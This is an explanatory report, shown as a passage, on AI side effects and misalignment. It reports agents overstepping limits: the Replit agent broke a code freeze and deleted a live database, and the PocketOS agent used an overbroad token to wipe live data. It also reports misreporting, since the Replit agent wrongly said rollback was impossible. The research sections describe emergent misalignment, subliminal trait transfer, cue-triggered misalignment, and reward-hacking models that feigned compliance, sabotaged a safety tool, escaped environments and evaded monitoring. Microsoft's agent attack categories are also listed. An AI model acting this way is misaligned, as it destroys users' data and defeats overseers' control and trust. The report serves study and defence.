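The agent could change this database directly because the app used it for both testing and live use. Lemkin had assumed that testing had a separate database. He had also declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, though The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) links that number to a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

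On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the database was gone. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces the agent's replies. The agent first wrote that the database appeared empty and that something must have happened since his last login. When he asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it said yes. It wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking", and run a command that replaced the tables with empty ones.

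The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. A user who believed the agent would have given up on data that still existed. The rollback feature was two months old, and Soto (2025) had described in *Replit App History* in May how it saved an app's database along with its code. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation covered it too. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. SaaStr calls the wrong answer a lie, but that lack of access could explain it without any intent to deceive.

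Masad responded publicly on 20 July, calling the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem, which Replit does not appear to have published.

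Masad confirmed that the agent deleted live data. Lemkin is the only source for the number and wording of the warnings, the fictional people and the successful rollback. The only explanation of why the agent ran the command comes from the agent itself, in replies that Lemkin posted as screenshots. That is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible account that may not match the actual cause. This agent was wrong about the rollback, and it claimed to have destroyed months of work on a project that was nine days old.

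### A side effect or a broken instruction

Suppose the agent's objective was for the app's pages to load without errors. A page can do that whether its table lists 1,206 people or nobody, so the agent gets full marks either way. An objective that names one result gives no weight to anything else. Deleting the records doesn't lower the agent's score, and if an empty table is slightly easier to work with, deleting them becomes the better choice under this objective. Few customers would think to list "keep the existing records" as a requirement, because a human programmer would take it for granted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) includes side effects of this kind among its five accident problems.

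The agent also disobeyed an instruction, which is a separate fault, since deleting the records on a day with no freeze would have done the same damage without breaking any instruction. The freeze was part of what Lemkin had asked for, so by breaking it the agent did its task badly, as any unreliable program might. The lost data is a side effect and belongs with the unmodelled influences.

The two faults need different fixes. Developers can prevent side effects by making the system take account of things that nobody listed. Enforcing a freeze requires software that blocks changes, because an agent that has ignored eleven warnings is unlikely to obey another. SaaStr complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

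SaaStr does not say what the agent was working on when it ran the command, so calling the deletion a side effect is partly a guess. A case from April 2026 is clearer. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it on its own. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that gave broad powers over the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. It deleted a storage volume that held the live database and the backups with a single request.

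The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

The agent was trying to repair a login, and its goal did not mention the live data. In a reply quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. It also admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covered only commands to Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases.

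This story comes mainly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and partly from the agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* therefore advises caution about the details. It reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but Techzine says some data from recent months could not be fully recovered.

### Putting a price on change

The formal remedy is to charge the system for changing its surroundings:

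score = reward − b × change

Here "change" measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and b sets the price.

In a simple example, a robot on a three-by-three grid starts in the middle of the bottom row and has to reach the middle of the top row. A vase stands on the centre square. Reaching the goal adds 0.9 to the robot's score, and each move subtracts 0.1. The direct route takes two moves, breaks the vase and scores 0.7. The detour takes four moves and scores 0.5. Without a penalty for changing its surroundings, the robot breaks the vase. If the objective subtracts b for each unit of change, and a broken vase counts as one unit, the direct route scores 0.7 − b, and the detour is better once b exceeds 0.2.

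This version works only because someone thought of the vase. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of change. One is relative reachability, which *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) credits to Krakovna and colleagues (2019). It penalises a system for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. Let R<sub>0</sub>(x) be how easily the system could reach a state x from the baseline, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately), and let R(x) be how easily it can reach x now. The change is the average, over all states, of

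max(0, R<sub>0</sub>(x) − R(x)).

The grid has 17 possible states: eight with the vase intact and the robot on one of the other squares, and nine with the vase broken and the robot on any square. The robot can reach all 17 at the start, but only nine after it breaks the vase. If the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter, the change is 8/17, or about 0.47, and b has to exceed 0.425. Nobody had to specify that vases are valuable, because the program only had to calculate that no move would restore a broken one.

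Turner and colleagues proposed another measure, attainable utility. The program keeps a list of other tasks, which it may never be assigned. Before each action, it estimates how well it could do each task if it acted and if it did nothing, then averages the absolute differences. Suppose the list has two tasks, keeping the vase intact and reaching the top left corner. Breaking the vase lowers the best possible score on the first from 1 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The average change is 0.5, so b has to exceed 0.4. But if both tasks had been about reaching corners, the change would have been zero and the robot would have broken the vase.

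Attainable utility penalizes gains as well as losses, while relative reachability, as defined here, penalizes only losses. An agent that picks up a token for a company's whole cloud account can suddenly do much more, so attainable utility would penalize it for taking the token and relative reachability would not.

The penalty b also has to be set correctly, because nearly every action changes something. If the detour wears the carpet slightly, and this counts as a change of 0.1, the detour scores 0.5 − 0.1b. With a broken vase again counting as 1, the detour beats the direct route when b is above about 0.22. When b is above 5, the robot does best by standing still. A developer can calculate this range of b for a world of nine squares, but not for an office.

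Both measures also depend on the system's own predictions. If the PocketOS agent really expected the deletion to affect only the staging copy, it would have predicted almost no change to the live system, so no value of b would have stopped it. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake by treating a reversible deletion as permanent.

### The choice of baseline

Measuring damage against the obvious baseline, the world as it was when the system started, can penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause. Suppose a customer closes her account while the agent is working, and the company rightly erases her data. Because the data is permanently gone, the agent is penalized even though it did nothing. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to block the erasure if it can.

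Designers can instead compare the world with how it would be if the system had never acted. The customer would have closed her account anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But suppose the agent earns its reward as soon as it stops a faulty program that is about to erase a table. Without the agent, the table would be gone, so a measure that penalizes every difference from the baseline penalizes the surviving table. After collecting the reward, the agent can then erase the table itself to remove the penalty.

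A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Earlier effects no longer count, so the agent has no reason to reverse them, even when it should. Once an agent has deleted a customer's records, doing nothing leaves them deleted, and under attainable utility, restoring them would count as a change. The comparison can also miss delayed damage, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight, unless the program simulates the consequences of each choice.

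### How often agents overstep

*Small agents should know what their tools do* points out that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects instead of training against them. Some well-known tests don't measure side effects. AgentHarm, from 2025, measures how readily agents carry out openly harmful requests, so it leaves out damage done while carrying out innocent ones.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests innocent requests with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the request permitted, and a program flagged any others. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage should not also comment on the internal ticket. The researchers ran 11 models, all from early 2026 or earlier, on every task. The agent made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs,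 and about half of those runs included one that was visible to people outside the organisation.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same number of tasks, but DeepSeek overstepped about three times as often. A company that compared only the number of completed tasks would miss this difference.

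Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. In one, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but there are two such emails. The models had instructions to ask when a request was unclear, but in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks they changed something without asking. Unauthorised changes were also more common when the target belonged to a series or a thread (22.1 per cent) than when it stood alone (9.4 per cent).

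One of the study's main figures is that 12.8 per cent of the runs that reached their goal also included an unauthorised change, but the scoring automatically treats the goal of every ambiguous task as reached. On the clear tasks alone, the figure is 4.1 per cent. More than half of the runs with unauthorised changes on clear tasks also missed the goal, so an ordinary test of task success would have marked them as failures. The study also counts unauthorised changes without weighing their harm, so a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as cancelling a series of meetings.

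### Separate systems, narrow permissions and undo

A benchmark can list the permitted changes for 201 tasks, but nobody does this for every request in daily use, so engineers set limits that apply to all requests. Replit's documentation now says that its agent cannot modify a live database and normally reads it through a read-only copy. This would have prevented the July deletion regardless of what the agent predicted or how many instructions it ignored. Some risk remains when the user publishes a new version, because the agent's changes to the structure of the test database then carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who doesn't confirm that a column was renamed can still lose its contents.

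PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent used a token to get past the separation. Separation works only if credentials for one environment don't work in the other, so it depends on narrow permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes Progent, a system in which developers write policies that give each tool call only the access it needs. Developers have to maintain these policies, and an agent with too little access can't finish its work. In principle, a penalty on change could also protect things that nobody thought to restrict, but access restrictions still work when the agent's predictions are wrong. Both agents here made confident mistakes about what their commands would do or had done.

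Making actions reversible limits the damage that gets past these barriers. Planning research traditionally calls an action reversible if further actions can restore the original state, but *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how far their effects can be undone. It also gives each task a reversibility ratio, which depends on the task's tools and is known before work begins.

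A rating fixed in advance can be wrong, however, because the same command may be reversible in one place and permanent in another. Lemkin could undo the deletion because Replit's supplier kept a history of the database, typically for up to seven days. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore bases an action's class on the details of the command and on whether the system has saved the earlier state. In the paper's experiments, recovery also depended on what had changed since that state was saved. For example, restoring yesterday's database brings back the deleted records but discards today's orders.

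An operator can require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, but the software first has to identify them. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker label it "destructive", but the label is only advisory. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. Their ratings are only drafts, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the label or the rating is wrong. When a reviewer using AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched the drafts.

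They also tested a guard based on these ratings on 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of them, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, and the guard would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have done so in 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. However, the 29 runs are a small sample, and they involved attacks, not accidents. Approval steps can also fail, as Microsoft's red team showed.

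## Training that changes more than intended: the insecure-code experiment

Training can also have side effects on tasks it did not cover. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then recommended violence and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer here is one that is malicious or encourages something illegal or unethical. Nature published an extended version of the study in January 2026.

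### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a request, such as for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a vulnerability. None of the examples mentioned the vulnerabilities. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

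The researchers found this by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They had earlier trained models on risky gambles, and those models described themselves as "bold". So they asked the insecure-code model to rate itself. It gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment. The researchers then began asking it innocent questions.

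The 20 per cent figure overstates how often the model misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the figure comes from eight questions the team picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several other models that Betley's team trained to narrow down the cause. One was trained on the same requests but with secure code as the answers. It showed no misalignment, so neither the extra training itself nor the use of code was the cause. For another, the researchers kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for teaching. This model also passed the misalignment tests, so the insecure code alone could not be responsible. The team also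 tested a jailbroken model, one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did but gave fewer malicious answers to innocent questions, so the insecure-code model had not simply lost its refusals.

The result of the teaching control now looks weaker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples and found significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Stating a harmless purpose in the training data limited where the misalignment appeared but did not prevent it.

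### Why a narrow lesson spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives the leading explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, which the researchers call personas. A malicious persona makes insecure code more likely, so training on insecure code strengthens that persona and makes its other behaviour more likely too.

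A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the teaching control fits this account. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of a malicious persona over a careful one. The malicious persona answers 90 per cent of ordinary requests with insecure code and the careful one 5 per cent, so each insecure example multiplies the odds by 18, and three examples raise them to about 59 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code to teach with, both personas supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Betley's team saw little misalignment when they trained on only 500 different examples.

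Wang and colleagues looked for these personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad examples and artificially strengthened each in turn. The feature with the greatest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour, because strengthening or weakening a mere symptom would not have these effects.

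The team saw the same spread when it used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong advice. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the model had probably learned the broader pattern already. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. The persona account doesn't yet explain why the form of the text matters so much.

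*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) develops a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues found that bad examples made a version of GPT-4o with no safety training about as misaligned as they made the ordinary version. Erosion may contribute in some models, but it can't explain that result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning also blurs the differences between personas, as well as favouring the bad ones.

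Misalignment also spreads less to some questions and tasks than to others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that answers tend to be worse when the model's internal representation of a question is closer to that of the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the kind of task mattered more than the subject. Misalignment stayed high when a model did the same task as in training, such as tutoring, in a new subject, and fell sharply when it did a different task in a similar subject.

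### Which models are affected

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Betley's team found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and none in GPT-4o mini unless they asked it for code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and compared the results with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

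Model size cannot be the only factor, because other training data affects much smaller models. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that the effect is brittle and depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

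Newer models may be more resistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Among the other six, newer models were not consistently less susceptible, so release date is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to fine-tune.

### A preference hidden in numbers

An expert could have found the flaws in the insecure code, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader would find no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue short sequences of numbers. A "student", which starts from the same base model, trains on these sequences without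 seeing the instruction. When asked about animals, the student names owls.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with several animals. They trained each student on 10,000 sequences, discarding any that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. In one series on a 7-billion-parameter model, 8.9 per cent of answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" mentioned wolves before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, the figure reached 50.4 per cent at the best setting.

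A toy example shows why the teacher and student need to start with the same parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. It outputs the number 2a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a by 0.1, which raises its number by 0.2. The student starts with the same a and b and is trained to match the teacher's number. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the number, for example raising a by 0.04 and b by 0.02. This moves the student's number halfway to the teacher's and also raises its preference for owls by 0.04, although the data never mentioned owls.

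A student with a different design might write the number b − 2a. The same training would raise its number by lowering a, so it would like owls less.

The general proof works in the same way. Let Δ be the list of changes that gave the teacher its preference, and δ the student's changes after one small step of imitation. Multiply each change in δ by the matching change in Δ and add up the results. If both models started from the same parameters, this sum, δ · Δ, cannot be negative. In the example it is 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0, or 0.004. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows what follows. The step changes the squared distance between student and teacher by

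|δ|² − 2(δ · Δ),

where |δ|² is the sum of the student's squared changes. When δ · Δ is positive and the step is small enough, the result is negative and the student moves towards the teacher. In the example it is 0.002 − 0.008, or −0.006. The proof covers one small step and gives no indication of how strong the preference will become over a full training run.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues got it only with LoRA, a common method that keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. It vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Without the prompt used in its training, the wolf-loving student mentioned wolves at most 13.1 per cent of the time. These tests used open models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the tests don't show what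 causes the effect that Cloud and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which students picked up misalignment this way, so the effect is not confined to harmless tastes.

### When learned cheating spreads

Developers rarely mean to teach a model to write insecure code or love owls, but they can reward cheating without noticing. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when that happens, summarised in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to hide its aims and feign compliance with safety rules, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for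 the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Anthropic ran a larger experiment in August 2026, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, the company's large model, in 80 environments that they knew had loopholes. They then gave it simulated security tasks, some modelled on recent incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The model left its permitted environment and attacked outside systems to get the answers, in one case after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to get round safety monitoring. An earlier version, not yet trained on the loopholes, never made an unauthorised attack.

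Both studies found that cheating spread beyond the training tasks, but the resulting misconduct differed. The 2025 model sabotaged safety research. The 2026 model showed no sign of that or of trying to preserve itself. It misbehaved to raise its score on the task at hand, and seemed well behaved wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar split in a smaller test, where a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored zero on their main test of misalignment but deceived more often.

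Anthropic trained both models specifically for these studies, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has such effects. Qi and colleagues tentatively call rewarded cheating a plausible risk factor in the recent incidents. The comparison with the earlier version supports this view, as does OpenAI's discovery that it had accidentally rewarded cheating in the research model behind most of the Hugging Face agents. There are signs of the same tendency in other models too. OpenAI reports that, even without special prompting, versions of several leading models saved during training reason about what their grader will reward.

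### Why these are unmodelled influences

An attacker could cause these effects deliberately by planting bad examples in the training data, but they can all occur without an attacker. OpenAI came across one by chance. Wang and colleagues report that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, suggested suicide to vulnerable users without any prompting. They think its training had probably generalised in an unintended way.

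The designers did not account for the link, inside the model, between the behaviour they train and behaviour they never considered. The secure-code control supports this explanation, since training on the same requests answered with secure code did no harm. In the cheating experiments, gaming of the objective explains why the models cheated in training, but not why one of them went on to weaken a safety tool.

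Reading the data may not reveal the problem. A reviewer who found vulnerabilities in a set of code would reasonably expect only that a model trained on it would write bad code, and a reviewer of the number sequences would find nothing wrong. In preliminary work titled *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on texts that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can raise or lower that tendency.

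In Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute expects emergent misalignment to happen rarely by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data practically never produces it. This is more reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own carefully checked documents than for large developers, whose reinforcement learning can reward bad behaviour that nobody put into the data.

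### Repairs, and misalignment that waits for a cue

Further training on good examples seems to reverse the misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice brought it down to 0.5 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* also found rapid recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the answers.

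A more serious problem is that this repair can be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models then did well on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code.

Mixing good examples into the bad ones also leaves misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the bad examples. In one experiment, a fifth of the training set consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation and tested the models with and without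 an instruction to format each answer as Python code.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, usual test | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the usual test would conclude that dilution had solved the problem. Any bad examples that slip into a real training set are diluted in the same way.

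Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training earlier, because models mostly learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early enough to avoid it preserved at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two, it preserved 75 and 87 per cent. They could not stop GPT-4o partway, but cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and preserved 97.7 per cent of the skill. A developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and the test may miss misalignment that appears only in response to a cue. The version of Qwen3-235B whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

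Anthropic gave its 2025 model, which had learned to cheat, the usual training on human preferences. The model then behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned in programming work. Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit cheating, worked better. In Anthropic's tests it greatly reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased that spread. The researchers' theory is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to connect cheating with deception and sabotage. Anthropic uses the method when it trains Claude, as a backstop for cheating that it fails to notice.

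Models inoculated while training on insecure code and other bad data also kept some misalignment that cues could bring back. Dubiński and colleagues triggered it with the inoculation prompt and even with prompts of the opposite meaning, though less often when the model had trained on its own answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt works better as a trigger the more closely the model's internal activity on it resembles its activity on the inoculation prompt. A developer could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test. Another study, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user openly asked for it.

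Looking inside the model can give earlier warning of misalignment. The feature for morally questionable characters became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. This method requires full access to the model and a sparse autoencoder trained for it.

The most direct remedy for learned cheating is to find and remove the loopholes before training. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to do this, after its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as some of its models later showed. Those checks now include a hacking test that has no permitted solution. But Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely largely on other AI models to set up and monitor them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, says checking every exercise for unintended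 solutions has become harder as this training has grown.

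## How published catalogues sort the same failures

Someone checking a new system for these failures could start from a published catalogue, but the catalogues differ considerably because their compilers sorted failures by different criteria. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from those that classify what harm it did. Other compilers have sorted failures by whether anyone attacked the system, how hard the failure would have been to prevent, or what the user could have done about it.

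### Lists of what could go wrong

Amodei and colleagues left attackers out and sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as their main example. The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective, which leads to side effects or reward hacking. They may know the right objective but be unable to check often whether the robot is meeting it, a problem called scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people don't want to be asked about every object on the floor. Even with the right objective, the robot may try something dangerous while it is learning, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). It may also take habits that were safe in the office onto a factory floor, where they may not be safe (distributional shift).

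*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by a team from Microsoft and Harvard, divides 17 failures by whether an adversary caused them. Eleven are intentional, including data poisoning, model stealing and tampering with a model that others download. Six are unintentional: reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift, incomplete testing, ordinary inputs that happen to fool the system, and common corruptions such as fog in a picture. For each attack, the team also noted whether it compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access. In seven of the eleven, the attacker does not break them. For example, someone who copies a model by sending it questions uses it as a customer would. The team wrote partly for lawyers, who need to know this because computer-crime laws often depend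 on whether access was authorised.

Security specialists commonly sort attacks on AI by the same three properties. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds a newer group, attacks that get round a generative model's safeguards. Hoffmann also cites a classification of attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2024.

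Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, described each failure along four dimensions rather than using a single list: its consequences (nine kinds), the degree of human intention behind it (four levels), how preventable it was (four levels), and the stage of the product's life at which the fault entered (six stages). This gives 864 combinations, even if each incident gets only one code per dimension. When an Amazon Alexa device recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts, they coded the harm as emotional and the failure as accidental and preventable with some difficulty, and placed the fault in both testing and operation.

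Microsoft published a separate taxonomy for agents in April 2025. It divides failures into security failures, which cost a system its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It also marks each failure as new with agents or already known from other AI systems. The Replit deletion fits awkwardly, because a customer's data became unavailable although nobody had attacked anything. In June 2026, after its red team's year of tests, Microsoft added seven categories:

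- Supply chain compromise: someone alters a plug-in, prompt template or tool description that the agent gets from outside.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal.
- Trust escalation between agents: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and another agent believes it.
- Visual attacks: tiny text or buttons outside the visible window mislead an agent that operates a computer through its screen.
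- Session contamination: material planted early in a session biases the agent's later steps.
- Plug-in abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example by having one server override the instructions of another.
- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a person.

These categories overlap. An attacker who hides an instruction in a tool's description commits both supply chain compromise and plug-in abuse.

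### Lists of what did go wrong

Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection built largely on press reports, and then tested them on a random sample of 200 incidents. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse of a harmless system, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where people use it.

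A testing company's software for catching cheats shows how human oversight can fail. It compared voices to find people who had taken English tests for others, and it flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a test was invalidated, yet they still invalidated more than half of those flagged, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. Chicago's gunshot detector is a case of integration harm. Its alerts sent police out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

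Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, asked what people could know, stop or undo when an agent failed. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases and defined 12 failure modes, grouped by whether the trouble arises while the agent is working, after something has gone wrong, or over repeated use. They file the Replit deletion under insufficient control, because the agent broke an explicit freeze. The nine-second PocketOS deletion illustrates a lack of time to intervene. Google's Antigravity agent wiped a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache. This illustrates a lack of effective repair, because the command bypassed the recycle bin and recovery largely failed.

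An engineer sorting by mechanism would probably classify all of these as side effects. Sorting by what the user lacked puts them in separate categories and suggests a different improvement for each: a software-enforced freeze, a delay before destructive commands, and backups the agent cannot reach.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, record separately who acted, how an event became public and whether anyone suffered harm. (The lead author is not the Kumar of the 2019 list.) They code the Copilot email flaw as a demonstration and the Replit deletion as realised harm. Of the registry's 487 records, 202 describe attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary, and 179 of these involved real harm. The other 285 describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only 5 of these involved real harm. The share of all records with harm, 38 per cent,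 therefore depends mostly on how many researchers' reports the registry contains, and a company can learn little from it about the risk of using an agent.

### The eight cases in three catalogues

The table lists the eight cases under the five problems of Amodei and colleagues, the 17 failures of Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues and the six mechanisms of Hoffmann. The placements follow the published definitions, but the catalogues' compilers did not make them, and another reader might place the cases differently. Four of the cases did no known harm outside a test, so Hoffmann's mechanisms fit them only in that the same events could do harm elsewhere.

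| Case | Accident problems (2016) | Intentional and unintentional failures (2019) | Harm mechanisms (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email flaw | None | Reprogramming (closest fit) | Attack on an AI system |
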